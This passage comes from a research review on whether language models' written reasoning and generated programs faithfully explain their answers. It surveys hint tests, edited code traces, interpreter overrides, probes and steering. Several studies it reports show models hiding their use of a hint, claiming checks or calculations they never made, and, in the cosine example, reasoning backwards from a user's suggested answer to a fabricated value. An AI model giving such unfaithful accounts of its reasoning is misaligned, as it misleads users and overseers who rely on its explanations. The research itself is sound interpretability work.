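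A system that returned the interpreter's result would have avoided the mistake about the geography students but not the one about the lamps. The lamp mistake is more worrying for anyone who reads programs as explanations, because the program and the answer agree and neither shows any sign of the suggestion. But one case is very little evidence. Treating dependent events as independent is a common mistake, and GPT-4o might have made it without the suggestion. To find out, researchers would need to run the question many times with and without the suggestion and compare how often the faulty code appears.

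The effect was much smaller than the one Turpin and colleagues had found, but this may be due more to the problems than to the model. GPT-3.5, which they had used, also fell only 5 points on MATH-MC, from 55% to 50%.

Hint tests on newer reasoning models have mostly looked at reasoning in words. *Lie to Me* cites an earlier study that found such models substantially more faithful than ordinary ones, but that earlier study used only one kind of hint and one benchmark. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026), however, describes reasoning models that used a hint while denying that they saw one. We can't infer from either paper how often a newer model would change its code to fit a suggestion.

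Researchers also disagree about what it means when a model doesn't mention a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it leaves the hint out. This disagreement matters even more for programs, because a calculation has no natural place to record that the user suggested an answer.

### Inconsistency without a hint

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that hint tests plant one known cue and measure one predefined behaviour. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) planted no cues and instead asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is A south of B?" and "Is B south of A?"

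Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always answered correctly that the Ajay River in India is not south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because they are in different hemispheres. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 attempts. In one of these, it argued that "south of" isn't meaningful for places on different continents, which sounds reasonable alone but conflicts with its argument about hemispheres.

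By the researchers' criteria, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. In some unfaithful pairs, the model gave different facts in its two answers, which may be because the order of the names affected which facts it recalled. That would not explain the median of 18% of unfaithful pairs in which the facts were the same and only the argument changed.

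The researchers also looked at problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1, tried one set of values for n = 2 that didn't work, and wrote that "careful examination" ruled out every larger n. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but the model hadn't proved it. When the researchers asked about that step in a separate conversation, the same model judged it invalid.

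Similarly, some programs check a few values and then return a general answer. The interpreter runs the checks, but the network produces the general answer.

### The same behaviour from different procedures

Suppose a solver passes every test of this kind on the pen problem. It adds when the shop buys, subtracts when the shop sells, gives the same answer when the sentences are reordered, and outputs a request for the question if it is missing. The solver might be tracking the events in the story, or matching word patterns detailed enough to distinguish a shop that sells pens from a shop that has just sold some. Each test can rule out a particular shortcut, such as always subtracting after "sells", but a more elaborate shortcut may still pass it.

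The tests also can't show what the network did between reading the problem and writing the program. A network that planned one calculation but wrote an equivalent one would respond to the same changes in the text as a network that wrote the calculation it planned. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore treat consistent behaviour as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to be faithful to the internal computation.

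Failures can be ambiguous as well. If a model can't unscramble a zigzag text, it never reaches the mathematics, so the failure is little evidence of how it chooses operations. Models can also fail in the same way for different internal reasons. Han and colleagues took 60 problems per model where changing a name or a number format had led to a wrong answer, and copied internal states from the original problem into the network as it processed the reworded one. This restored the right answer in 43 cases for Llama-3, 3 for Mistral and none for Qwen2.5.

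## What happens when the program or its result is changed

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on a program by editing the program and leaving the problem unchanged. In the pen problem, the simplest edit turns the minus sign into a plus, so (3 × 12) − 10 becomes (3 × 12) + 10. If the reported answer depends on the program, it should change from 26 to 46.

A system that returns the interpreter's result has to answer 46. A language model that reads its own program before writing an answer still has the story in its input, so it may answer 46 by following the edited program or 26 by following the story. Researchers can also change only the program's result, by giving the model 25 where the interpreter returned 26.

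### Editing a structure that determines the answer

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to 12 open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters. In each task, the model first writes an intermediate structure and must then apply a fixed rule itself to get the answer. The researchers edit the structure within the model's response and have the model rewrite only the answer. Because the rule is fixed, each edited structure has exactly one correct answer.

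None of their four benchmarks contains math word problems. In RiceChem, the model grades a student's chemistry answer by marking checklist items true or false, and the grade is the number of true items. In AVeriTeC, it checks a claim by answering yes-or-no questions, and in TabFact, it checks a statement by writing a query about a table. In CRUXEval, the closest to the pen problem, the model gets a short Python function and an input, writes a trace of the variables' values line by line, and gives the output. One function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the trace contains y = 4 and the output is 8. If the researchers change the 4 to a 7, the output should become 14.

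They calculate two scores:

$$F_{\text{ID}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(m_i) = y_i\big]$$

$$F_{\text{Strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[C(m_i) = y_i \ \text{ and } \ C(m_i^*) = y_i^*\big]$$

Here m is the structure the model wrote, y is its answer, C is the fixed rule, and N is the number of examples. Asterisks mark the edited structure and the answer the model gives after the edit. The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it isn't. F_ID is the share of examples in which the model's answer agrees with its own structure, and F_Strong is the share in which the answer agrees both before and after the edit. If a model writes (3 × 12) − 10 and answers 26, the example counts towards F_ID. To count towards F_Strong, the model would also have to answer 46 after the edit.

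The average gap between the scores was about 18 to 23 percentage points on three of the benchmarks and about 7 on TabFact. Some of the largest gaps were on the code traces:

| Model | Agrees before the edit (F_ID) | Agrees after the edit | Agrees both times (F_Strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Falcon-3 7B | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
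| Qwen-3 32B | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.74 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

A model can score lower on F_Strong than on F_ID without ignoring the edit. A model that always works from its trace but makes random mistakes in 20% of its calculations would score 0.80 on F_ID and 0.64 on F_Strong, which requires two correct calculations. Gemma-2's drop is no bigger than this would predict. But the same reasoning predicts an F_Strong of about 0.55 for Qwen3-235B, and it scored 0.16. After the edit, it agreed with the trace half as often as Gemma-2, which has 2 billion parameters, and it seems very unlikely that the larger model is worse at doubling a 7. Somov and colleagues think the stronger models compute the output directly from the function and its input, which are both still in the prompt.

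The models also had some reason to disregard the edits, because the edited trace contains a mistake (3 + 1 isn't 7) and a model that answers 8 might be correcting it. The researchers tried telling the models that someone might have altered the structure and, in the strongest version, that they should treat it as the ultimate truth. On the code traces, Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong was 0.30 with either instruction or with neither. On the other benchmarks, the instructions helped some models and made others worse.

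When a model wrote a wrong structure, the researchers replaced it with the right one. Models generally followed these corrections less often than edits that spoiled a correct structure. This may be partly because the corrections were all on examples the model had already got wrong, which were probably harder. Still, this result weakens the argument that users can simply correct a bad program. If the model had written (3 × 12) + 10 and a user changed the plus to a minus, an interpreter would return 26, but a model reading the corrected program might still answer 46.

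### Handing the last step to a tool

Somov and colleagues then had eight of the models pass the structure to an ordinary software tool that applies the rule, and counted the tool's output as the answer. The gap fell below 0.03 for most combinations of model and benchmark. The main exceptions were two small models on the grading task, Gemma-2 2B (0.26) and Falcon-3 3B (0.18), which may have had trouble writing a correct call to the tool.

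This version of the test is much easier. On the pen problem, a model would only have to copy (3 × 12) + 10 into the tool call, and the software would return 46. Somov and colleagues generally take the improvement as evidence that models had found the rule hard to carry out. For the code traces, however, they say that capable models had been bypassing the trace and that the tool prevented this. The improvement doesn't show which explanation is right, because a tool would fix either problem. The largest model's very poor performance without the tool is better evidence for bypassing.

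Either way, the tool only ensures that the answer follows from the structure. Researchers edit a program after the network has written it, so the edit can't affect how the network wrote it. If someone changes the minus to a plus, the story-tracking and word-matching solvers from earlier both return 46 and get perfect scores. To study how each solver produced the minus sign, researchers have to change the problem or the network's internal states before the program is written.

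Training can also make a model follow edits more often. Somov and colleagues used preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make one kind more likely than the other. In each pair, the preferred response followed the edited structure and the other kept the original answer. Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong rose from 0.52 to 0.73 on the grading task and from 0.30 to 0.37 on the code traces. On the fact-checking task, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92% and its F_ID from 0.72 to 0.93, but its F_Strong fell from 0.31 to 0.29. A better match between verdicts and checklists therefore doesn't show that the verdicts depend more on the checklists.

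### When a model overrides the interpreter

Math models that alternate between reasoning and code can go against a program's result even when no one has edited it. *When to Trust Tools?* audits more than 32,000 solutions by open models trained to use a Python interpreter. Between 40% and 60% of the wrong answers involved a conflict between the model's reasoning and the interpreter's output, and in over half of these conflicts the model kept to its own reasoning.

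One problem asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The interpreter returned the correct answer, 17, but the model had reached 18 in its written reasoning and answered 18. In tests of four models on four sets of problems, this "Tool Ignored" error made up at least 15% of each model's errors on each set.

These are shares of wrong answers, so they don't show how often models override the interpreter overall. The classifying was also done by a language model, which was prompted to judge whether the code's result was correct. A solution can meet that description even if the model used the result and made a slip afterwards. The standard prompt for one family of models also describes the interpreter's output as merely auxiliary and includes the line "you can choose to believe or not believe it", so some of the conflicts may reflect this instruction.

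The researchers also tried a remedy that needs no extra training. Whenever the model runs code, their system calculates how confident the model was in the code's tokens. If confidence is high, the system inserts a sentence into the model's reasoning telling it to believe the result. If confidence is low, the sentence prompts it to reconsider. Average accuracy rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points. So a single sentence inserted after the program runs can affect whether the answer follows the program's result. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) describes a similar fix for models that recheck correct output by hand, which it calls "code result distrust". Its system inserts a hint that there is no need to doubt Python's calculations.

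Other models rely too heavily on the interpreter. *From Proof to Program* looked at solutions that had correct answers but showed signs of poor reasoning. In over half of them, the model had used the interpreter's output in place of an argument, sometimes with phrases such as "systematic checks show". In such cases, the answer may well depend on code that doesn't prove it.

A model can also write that it ran a calculation when it didn't. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found that this was rare and happened only in smaller models. Its benchmark takes each answer from the interpreter instead of the model's text, so a made-up result can't count as the answer.

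### Giving the model a false result

In the audit, the models' mistakes determined when a conflict arose, but researchers can also create one by changing what the tool returns. *Tools Fail* (2024) used a broken calculator to test whether the model detected wrong results. For (2 + 3) × 5, the calculator might return 21, 205 or −25 instead of 25.

*When Tools Lie* (Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi, 2026) tested more recent models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 31 fairly easy math problems. In each attempt, a hidden program replaced one tool result with a plausible wrong value. Haiku still gave the right final answer in 21 of 29 cases (72.4%) and Sonnet in 22 of 27 (81.5%), so the false value didn't determine the answer in those cases.

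However, the models may still have relied on the tool. Only one call in each attempt returned a false result, so a model that called the tool again got a genuine one. When the researchers made the models review their work before finishing, all 55 answers were correct, but in 50 of those cases the model had called a tool again after the false result. In one of these, Sonnet received 88/5 as the value of 2x² − 2 at x = 3. It noted that the value should be 16, repeated the call, got 16 and submitted that.

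In two other versions of the experiment, where checking was optional, the models were right in only 12 of the 31 cases in which they made no visible check. These models therefore seem to have relied on the tool by default and overridden it mainly after checking. The models in the audit may behave differently because of their training, or they may only seem to differ because the audit's figures come from wrong answers.

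A system that always returned the tool's result would have passed on every false value that reached the final step. When Sonnet rejects 88/5, its answer is right because it didn't follow the tool. But since the model may have replaced a program's result with its own, it is harder to treat the program as the explanation of the answer.

### Edits to reasoning in words

Chain-of-thought experiments help show what it means when an edit doesn't change a model's answer. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) changed numbers in correct solutions to word problems and let the model continue. Sometimes the model identified the error and corrected it before reaching the right answer. At other times it reached the right answer without mentioning the error, so its written steps did not lead to that answer.

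How often a model recovers from an edit depends partly on how easy the edit is to spot. GPT-4 recovered most often when the correct number appeared earlier in the text, and least often when the researchers had changed a calculated number in two places. In the pen problem, a model could easily repair a 13 that should be 12, because the story contains the 12. It would have more trouble with a solution that multiplies 3 by 12 to get 37 and then uses 37 again in the next line. All three models in the study also recovered more often from large errors than from small ones.

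Newer reasoning models recover from most edits to their reasoning. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) interrupted nine models partway through problems that all nine could solve. They inserted wrong steps, invented facts, random characters or passages from Wikipedia, then let each model continue. The models, especially the larger ones, usually still reached the right answer, often after writing phrases such as "wait" or "let me check". Recovery could more than triple the length of the reasoning. Since the models had to reason so much more to get back to the answer, their recovery seems to be weak evidence that the original reasoning was post-hoc.

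Somov and colleagues' models had no such opportunity, because they had to give the answer immediately after the edited structure. If a model answered 8 instead of 14, its response didn't show whether it had detected a mistake or had never used the trace.

Models can also follow wrong reasoning on problems they could solve without it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes ten addition problems that two versions of a model answered correctly without written steps. When given another version's reasoning, which ended in a wrong answer, both gave that answer on all ten. The text affected the output, although the models may only have copied the number at the end.

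### Hiding the mathematics

Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *KisMATH*, hid parts of the reasoning instead of editing it. They tested 15 open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,671 problems with written solutions. While a model produced its answer, they blocked its attention to chosen words or symbols in the solution, so that no information could flow from them to the answer.

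Blocking the mathematical expressions that link the question to the answer made all 15 models much less certain of the answer. On the GSM8K word problems, blocking these expressions changed the answer 70.9% of the time on average, while blocking everything else in the solution changed it only 10.3% of the time. In the pens example, a model would usually still answer 26 if it could attend to "3 × 12 = 36" and "36 − 10 = 26" but not to the words around them.

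On competition problems, the difference was mostly not statistically significant. Saha and colleagues suggest that more of the argument there is in the words, such as which condition a step depends on.

This is strong evidence that the written mathematics is a mediator, meaning that the question affects the answer through it. But OpenAI's o3 wrote all the solutions, so the experiment doesn't show how the 15 models use their own reasoning. The blocked expressions could also include the final result. If a solution ends with "36 − 10 = 26", blocking that line stops the model from copying the 26, so the answer may change even if the model never used the subtraction. Editing the line can better distinguish copying the result from using the subtraction. If changing only the 36 to 37 leads the model to answer 27, it must have used the subtraction.

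### Ordinary and reasoning models

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, compared five ordinary language models with five reasoning models on arithmetic, math problems and logic. They made two changes. They replaced the model's reasoning with random reasoning, which should affect the answer if the answer depends on it. Separately, they added a remark to the prompt that suggested a wrong answer, which should have no effect. They then sorted each pairing of a model with a set of problems into one of four types, according to which changes significantly reduced accuracy:

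| Type | Random reasoning reduces accuracy | Suggestion reduces accuracy | Ordinary models | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain (the ideal) | Yes | No | 30% | 63% |
| Common cause | No | Yes | 20% | 3% |
| Full connection | Yes | Yes | 23% | 30% |
| Isolation | No | No | 27% | 3% |

Fu and colleagues attribute the improvement to reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, whose training included this method, had the ideal type on five of six sets of problems. The other three reasoning models, which had learned by imitating R1's solutions, had the ideal type on three of six, the same as an ordinary Qwen model. Imitation made them more accurate but did not make their answers depend on their reasoning in the ideal way.

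The percentages are rough, because each one covers only 30 pairings and the types depend on a test of statistical significance. Random reasoning lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 7% on a logic set with 204 problems, which counted as no effect, but a suggested answer lowered DeepSeek-R1's by less than 2% on 500 addition problems, which did count as one. With more logic problems, GPT-4's drop might also have counted as an effect.

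GPT-4's individual scores are more informative than its types. When its reasoning was replaced with random text, its accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0% on three-digit multiplication, but only from 94.6% to 93.2% on GSM8K. Fu and colleagues describe the GSM8K result as memorizing. It may be, but GPT-4 might also have ignored the random text and solved the problems again.

### How the results fit together

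Hiding the expressions changed most answers to grade-school problems in *KisMATH*, but random reasoning hardly affected GPT-4 on problems from the same collection. One likely reason for the difference is that GPT-4 had another way to reach the answer and many of the 15 smaller models didn't. The smaller models' answers stayed the same on about 29% of the problems, which falls between the shares of GSM8K that the two Qwen models mentioned earlier solved without writing any steps. The match may be partly coincidence because the models and methods differ, but it is roughly what we would expect if the smaller models needed the written steps for the other problems.

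The same explanation fits Somov and colleagues' results. On the fact-checking task, the models averaged 82% accuracy without a checklist, so they could easily reach a verdict without using one. On the grading task, they averaged only 27% without a checklist, and the strongest models followed edits fairly well, with gaps of 6 to 13 points. On the code traces, the largest model probably followed the edits least because it could work out the output directly.

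But a model that doesn't need the written steps may still use them, as the ten addition problems show. The form of the change probably matters, because a model can easily ignore random text but can copy the number at the end of a fluent solution.

A current language model can easily solve the pen problem without a program, so editing the program might well leave the answer unchanged. If the model replies 26 and explains that the shop sold the pens, so the plus must be a mistake, it has read the edited program and rejected it. It could still have relied on the original version. A 26 without an explanation is harder to interpret, since the model may have silently made the same correction or never used the program. In both cases, the 26 didn't come from the edited program, which evaluates to 46.

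## What measurements inside the network show

If a model still answers 26 after someone edits its program to give 46, the output doesn't show whether the model had reached 26 before writing any code, but its activations might. Researchers use probes to test whether the activations contain the answer, or a plan for reaching it, before the model writes either one.

### How to train a probe

Suppose we want to know whether a network distinguishes pens that leave the shop from pens that arrive. We could collect a thousand word problems, half in which a quantity is removed and half in which one is added, and run them all through the network. For each problem we save the activations at one layer and one position, such as the last word of the question. This gives a vector h, which we label 1 for removal or 0 for addition. The network's weights stay fixed. We train only the probe, which can be as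 simple as

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here w is a list of weights, b is a single number, and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the output ŷ is close to the labels, and we then test the probe on new problems. Cox and colleagues used an even simpler method for their yes-or-no questions. They averaged the activations before "yes" answers and before "no" answers separately, subtracted one average from the other, and scored each new example by how closely its activations pointed in the direction of the difference.

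Researchers keep probes simple because a powerful classifier could compute the label from information about the text that remains in the network's activations. The probe's success would then not show that the network itself had computed the label.

A probe's high accuracy can also be meaningless without a baseline. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained probes for six tasks. A probe that always predicted "no" would have been right 92% of the time on one task and 83% on another. They therefore also report accuracy separately for "yes" and "no" cases, since such a probe would get every "yes" case wrong.

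Their other control was a network with the same design but random weights. Even an untrained network passes on some information about the words it receives, and a probe might learn the task from that information. If a probe does as well on the random network as on the trained one, its accuracy is not evidence of anything the network learned in training. Ye and colleagues needed this control more than most probing studies do, because their probes include a small trainable change to the network's input layer as well as the classifier. The probes did far better on the trained network, except on some of the hardest problems.

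Neither control shows whether the probe detects removal itself or only words associated with it. If all our removal problems contain words like "sells" or "eats", the probe can succeed by detecting those words, and it would do just as well on the word-matching solver from earlier. The test problems should include some where such a word appears but nothing is removed, like the one about the shop that sells pens but has just bought 10 more.

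Even the right information may be there without being of any use to the network. After reading the pen problem, a network's activations probably contain a good deal about shops, none of which matters to (3 × 12) − 10. To test whether the network uses what a probe has found, researchers can push the activations along the probe's direction and see if the output changes. This is called steering:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

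The number α sets the strength and direction of the push. A large enough push in any direction may disrupt the network, so researchers usually compare the push with one of the same size in an unrelated direction.

A probe's failure is also hard to interpret. A simple probe detects information only if it lies along a direction in the activations, and the network may store it in some other form.

### A plan before the first line

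Ye and colleagues trained small language models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. They used software to generate the problems. Each problem has sentences such as "The number of each Film Studio's Messenger Backpack equals 13", in random order, followed by a question about one quantity. Many of the other quantities are irrelevant to the question. To keep the numbers small, the arithmetic is modulo 23, so results start again from 0 after 22 (3 × 12 would be 13).

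The training solutions contain only the steps needed to answer the question. For example, if X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, the solution to a question about Y calculates X and Y but not E. Each step names a quantity, assigns it a letter and works out its value.

The models solved 99% of new problems of the kind they had trained on, and also did well on longer ones. They can't have memorised the solution patterns, because the training and test problems used different patterns and even the easier set had at least 7 billion possible ones. The models almost never calculated a quantity they didn't need. They did so more often when the researchers replaced the original question with a new one, but still averaged less than one unnecessary calculation per solution.

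A model that leaves out E must have determined that E is irrelevant by the point where it would have written it. The probes suggest that this happens much earlier. After the model had read the problem and the question, but before it wrote anything, a probe could identify which quantities the solution would need. On the harder set, where training solutions had at most 21 steps, the probe was 99.6% accurate for 21-step problems and 95.5% for 32-step ones.

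A second probe tested whether the model had encoded which quantities depend on which others. It was about 99% accurate before the model had received the question, even for quantities that turned out not to matter. The model didn't need these dependencies to write the solution, so a probe can read information that the output doesn't require. This probe alone doesn't show that the model solves problems by using a map of dependencies.

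The evidence that the models used the first kind of information is better, because the probe's mistakes often match the models'. With the swapped questions, the models sometimes calculated quantities they didn't need. They calculated 1,566 of these in the 32-step problems, and the probe had misclassified 76% of them as necessary before the solution began. Its error rate across all quantities in those problems was only 8%. If the probe were detecting information the models didn't use, there would be no particular reason for their mistakes to coincide. This is still a correlation, and confusing wording could have caused both sets of mistakes independently.

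The probes also suggest that the model works in a different order from its written solution. Ye and colleagues found that the early layers of a 20-layer model could identify needed quantities close to the one in the question, while those further back required deeper layers. This looks like working backwards from the question, much as GTS starts from the root of its tree. But the model writes its solution forwards, beginning with quantities it can calculate at once. If a solver like this wrote the multiplication in the pen problem first, it might still have identified the subtraction first.

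These results are some evidence that a program reflects a plan, but the test problems lack much of what makes the pen problem hard. They state every calculation explicitly, as in "5 times as much as the sum of", so the model never has to infer that a sale means subtraction. The experiment therefore tests how the model chooses and orders steps, but little of how it translates a story into mathematics.

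The six probes also don't show whether the final answer was present from the start. One looked for the values of quantities, but the researchers set its correct label to "unknown" for any quantity the model hadn't yet calculated in writing, so a value the network had worked out early would not have counted.

### The operation, then the numbers

In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) studied pretrained models on stories where the model has to infer the operation, such as when somebody buys or eats something. They generated 3,600 one- or two-step problems and had the models answer without writing out any reasoning.

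A language model's last layer scores every word or symbol that could come next. The researchers applied the same scoring to earlier layers, which requires no trained probe. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, the correct operation began to stand out at the last word of the prompt around layers 13 and 14. The numbers arrived at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began at about layer 18. Qu and Gomes reported the same order in their 80-layer model.

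Cheng and colleagues then copied internal states from one problem into another to check that the model used what they had found. One problem called for 5 + 3 and the other for 11 − 7. When they copied the state from layer 13 or 14 of the addition problem into the subtraction problem, the model became more likely to answer 18, which is 11 + 7, so the 
copy had transferred the operation but not the numbers. Copying a state from layer 15 or later transferred the numbers too, and 8 became the more likely answer.

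The experiment closest to program writing used problems with letters instead of numbers, so the model had to write an expression such as x − y. When the model was about to write the x, its middle layers already contained the subtraction. When the researchers copied the state of those layers into a problem that called for 5 + 3, the model favoured 2 over 8.

The operation was therefore present in the network before the model had written any of the expression, in a form the network could use. But the network used it to calculate a number in a different problem. In the original problem, the model would write x, process the text again with the x included, and then write the minus sign. It might get the minus sign from the early state or infer it again from the story. To find out, researchers would have to change the early state and see whether the expression changed.

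The study also provides newer evidence that models can write expressions they can't evaluate. The largest model it tested, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, wrote a correct expression with letters for about 77% of GSM8K problems, and chain of thought improved this by only 1.3 percentage points. On the original problems with numbers, chain of thought added 59.7 points, so the model can't have solved more than about 40% without it. For roughly a third of the problems or more, the model could write the expression without reasoning in words but couldn't give the answer that way. In these cases, as in Gao and colleagues' results for Codex, the model is unlikely to have started from the answer.

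None of these experiments involved a solver like GTS, but their methods could be applied to one. For example, a probe could test whether the vector for the root's goal distinguishes a sale from a purchase when the wording is otherwise the same. Looking for the 26 would be pointless in a solver that receives only placeholders.

### Answers that precede the reasoning

A language model does receive the numbers. Three studies from 2026 tested how early language models settle on an answer or a decision, but only one of them included mathematics problems.

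| Study | Models | Tasks | Mathematics | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox and colleagues | Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion parameters), Qwen 2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion) | Yes-or-no questions about anachronisms, logic, social behaviour and sport | No | Before any reasoning, probes predicted the answer with scores of 0.69 to 1.00 |
| Datta and colleagues | Qwen3 (4 to 30 billion), GPT-OSS-20B | Multiple choice, numeric answers, search queries, choice of tool | The numeric-answer problems | On these, the answer stayed the same throughout in 8% to 31% of cases |
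| Esakkiraja and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, GLM-Z1-9B | Deciding whether to call a tool | No | Before any reasoning, probes predicted the decision with scores above 0.90 |

The scores for the two probing studies are on the scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

When Cox and colleagues steered models towards the opposite answer, the answers changed more often than with an equally large push in an unrelated direction. This difference was clearest in the larger models. The unrelated push also changed some answers, and at high strengths it changed about half, as we would expect from a model reduced to guessing between yes and no. However, the researchers kept steering while the model wrote its reasoning and final answer, so they acknowledge that some of the effect may come from pushing the model towards a particular word at the end. In a separate test on a reasoning model, a probe had some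 success at predicting the answer, but steering rarely changed it.

Their results also show that a model can have an answer before it reasons and still follow the reasoning to a different one. On the questions about anachronisms, the probes were almost perfect, scoring at least 0.988 for every model. But when the researchers replaced a model's reasoning with an argument for the wrong answer, each of the five models changed its answer more than half the time. Similarly, finding 26 in a network's activations before it writes any code wouldn't show that it will report 26 whatever the interpreter returns.

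Datta and colleagues mostly interrupted models instead of reading their activations. Their title, *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, fits some of their tasks much better than others. When choosing a tool, models kept the same choice from start to finish in 87% to 99% of cases. On the mathematics problems, the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, kept the same answer in only 19% of cases, and no model did so in more than 31%. Some of the changes were brief lapses, but after the researchers filtered those out, models still kept the same answer in only 13% to 38% of cases.

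On most of these mathematics problems, the models did not begin with their final answer, but they usually reached it well before they stopped reasoning. Between 25% and 51% of the reasoning came after the last change of answer. The researchers also trained a probe to predict from the activations whether a model's current answer would be its final one. By using the probe to decide when to stop Qwen3-4B, they could save about 1,000 tokens per mathematics problem and lose only about 4% in accuracy.

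This matters for reasoning models that write code, because the code often comes after a long chain of thought. If the answer settles halfway through that chain, the model may have had the 26 for hundreds of words before it wrote (3 × 12) − 10. This is an inference from written reasoning, since Datta and colleagues didn't have their models write programs. Stopping a model just before its first line of code and making it answer would be a fairly easy way to test it.

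Esakkiraja and colleagues studied decisions about using tools, which seems closer to program writing. Their probes predicted these decisions successfully before any reasoning, did worse early in the reasoning, and recovered by the end. But the initial success may be partly due to the prompts. Some requests came with no tools and others with tools that didn't fit, so a probe could do well by detecting an obvious mismatch.

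Steering is better evidence that the models used this information. At the strongest setting, it reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, the set of problems and the direction of the push. A push of similar size in an unrelated direction reversed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally replied that it couldn't play the song. When the researchers pushed it towards using tools, its reasoning led it to set the volume to 100.

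A math solver might likewise select Python first and generate reasons for needing it afterward, but that would not determine which program it writes.

In mathematics, we therefore have better evidence that models form plans early than that they form answers early. Ye and colleagues' solutions and Cheng and colleagues' expressions closely resemble generated programs, and in both cases the structure was present inside the network before the model wrote it. The strongest evidence for early answers comes from questions about topics such as sport and social behaviour.

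### How networks do arithmetic

A network that works out a number itself may not use the method people would expect. In the Anthropic study of 36 + 59, Claude combined a rough estimate with an exact last digit, but described carrying the 1. That description probably came from the many explanations of addition in its training data, and learning to produce such an explanation is separate from learning to add.

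The component that Claude used to combine the final 6 and the final 9 was also active in texts that didn't look like addition problems. One was a list of academic references, where the model had to predict the year of a journal volume. The volume number ended in 6 and the year before the journal's first issue ended in 9, so the year of the volume had to end in 5. When the researchers replaced this component with one for two final 9s, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, which shows that the model had been using the component to predict the year.

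Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found something similar in four open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They used bare calculations such as "226 − 68 =" and looked for the parts of each network that mattered. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, they could replace the activations of everything else with average values and still keep 96% of the model's performance on calculations it normally got right. Within the important layers, about 200 neurons per layer were enough, or 1.5% of the total. (A neuron here is a single number among the activations.)

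Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern in the numbers. One is active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others might respond when both numbers are odd or when one of them falls within a certain range. For 226 − 68, each neuron whose pattern fits adds a little to the score of 158, which ends up the highest, though no single neuron computes the answer. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". They classified 91% of the most important neurons as heuristics, but they counted any neuron whose activity overlapped enough with one of their patterns, so some matches may be loose.

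They also trained a probe to pick the answer out of 1,000 possible numbers. It succeeded only at the equals sign, and only from layer 16 onwards. When the network processed the 68, it had both numbers and the minus sign, but the probe couldn't yet find the result. This suggests that a network doesn't automatically evaluate every expression it reads, and may do so only when it has to write the result next. If so, a model that writes "pens_at_start - pens_sold" and moves on to the next line may never calculate the 26. But the evidence comes from calculations with only two numbers, and a simple probe could have missed a result stored in another form.

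How a network does arithmetic matters most when the program contains a hard-coded answer, as some models' programs often do. Take this program for the pens:

```
# 3 boxes of 12 is 36, minus 10 sold is 26
pens_left = 26
```

The comment sets out a correct method, but the interpreter ignores it, and the network may have reached 26 by combining a rough estimate with a last digit. The comment therefore shouldn't be taken as a description of how the network got its answer, just as Claude's account of carrying the 1 shouldn't be taken as a description of how it added. If the network's rules had favoured 27, the program would return 27. In a program that prints 36 − 10, the same doubt applies to the multiplication but not to the subtraction, which the interpreter performs.

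When the program is `boxes * pens_per_box - pens_sold`, the interpreter does all the arithmetic by fixed, public rules. We don't need to know how the network would have multiplied 3 by 12, because its method doesn't affect the result. We would like to know why it chose to multiply and then subtract, but research on bare sums can't explain that choice, because the prompt already gives the operations.

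The network's own arithmetic can still matter if the model gets an answer first and then chooses steps that lead to it. Anthropic's researchers found Claude doing this in written reasoning. The problem involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the prompt said the user had worked it out by hand and got 4. Claude couldn't calculate the cosine. Its activations showed it dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude's reasoning arrived at the new one.

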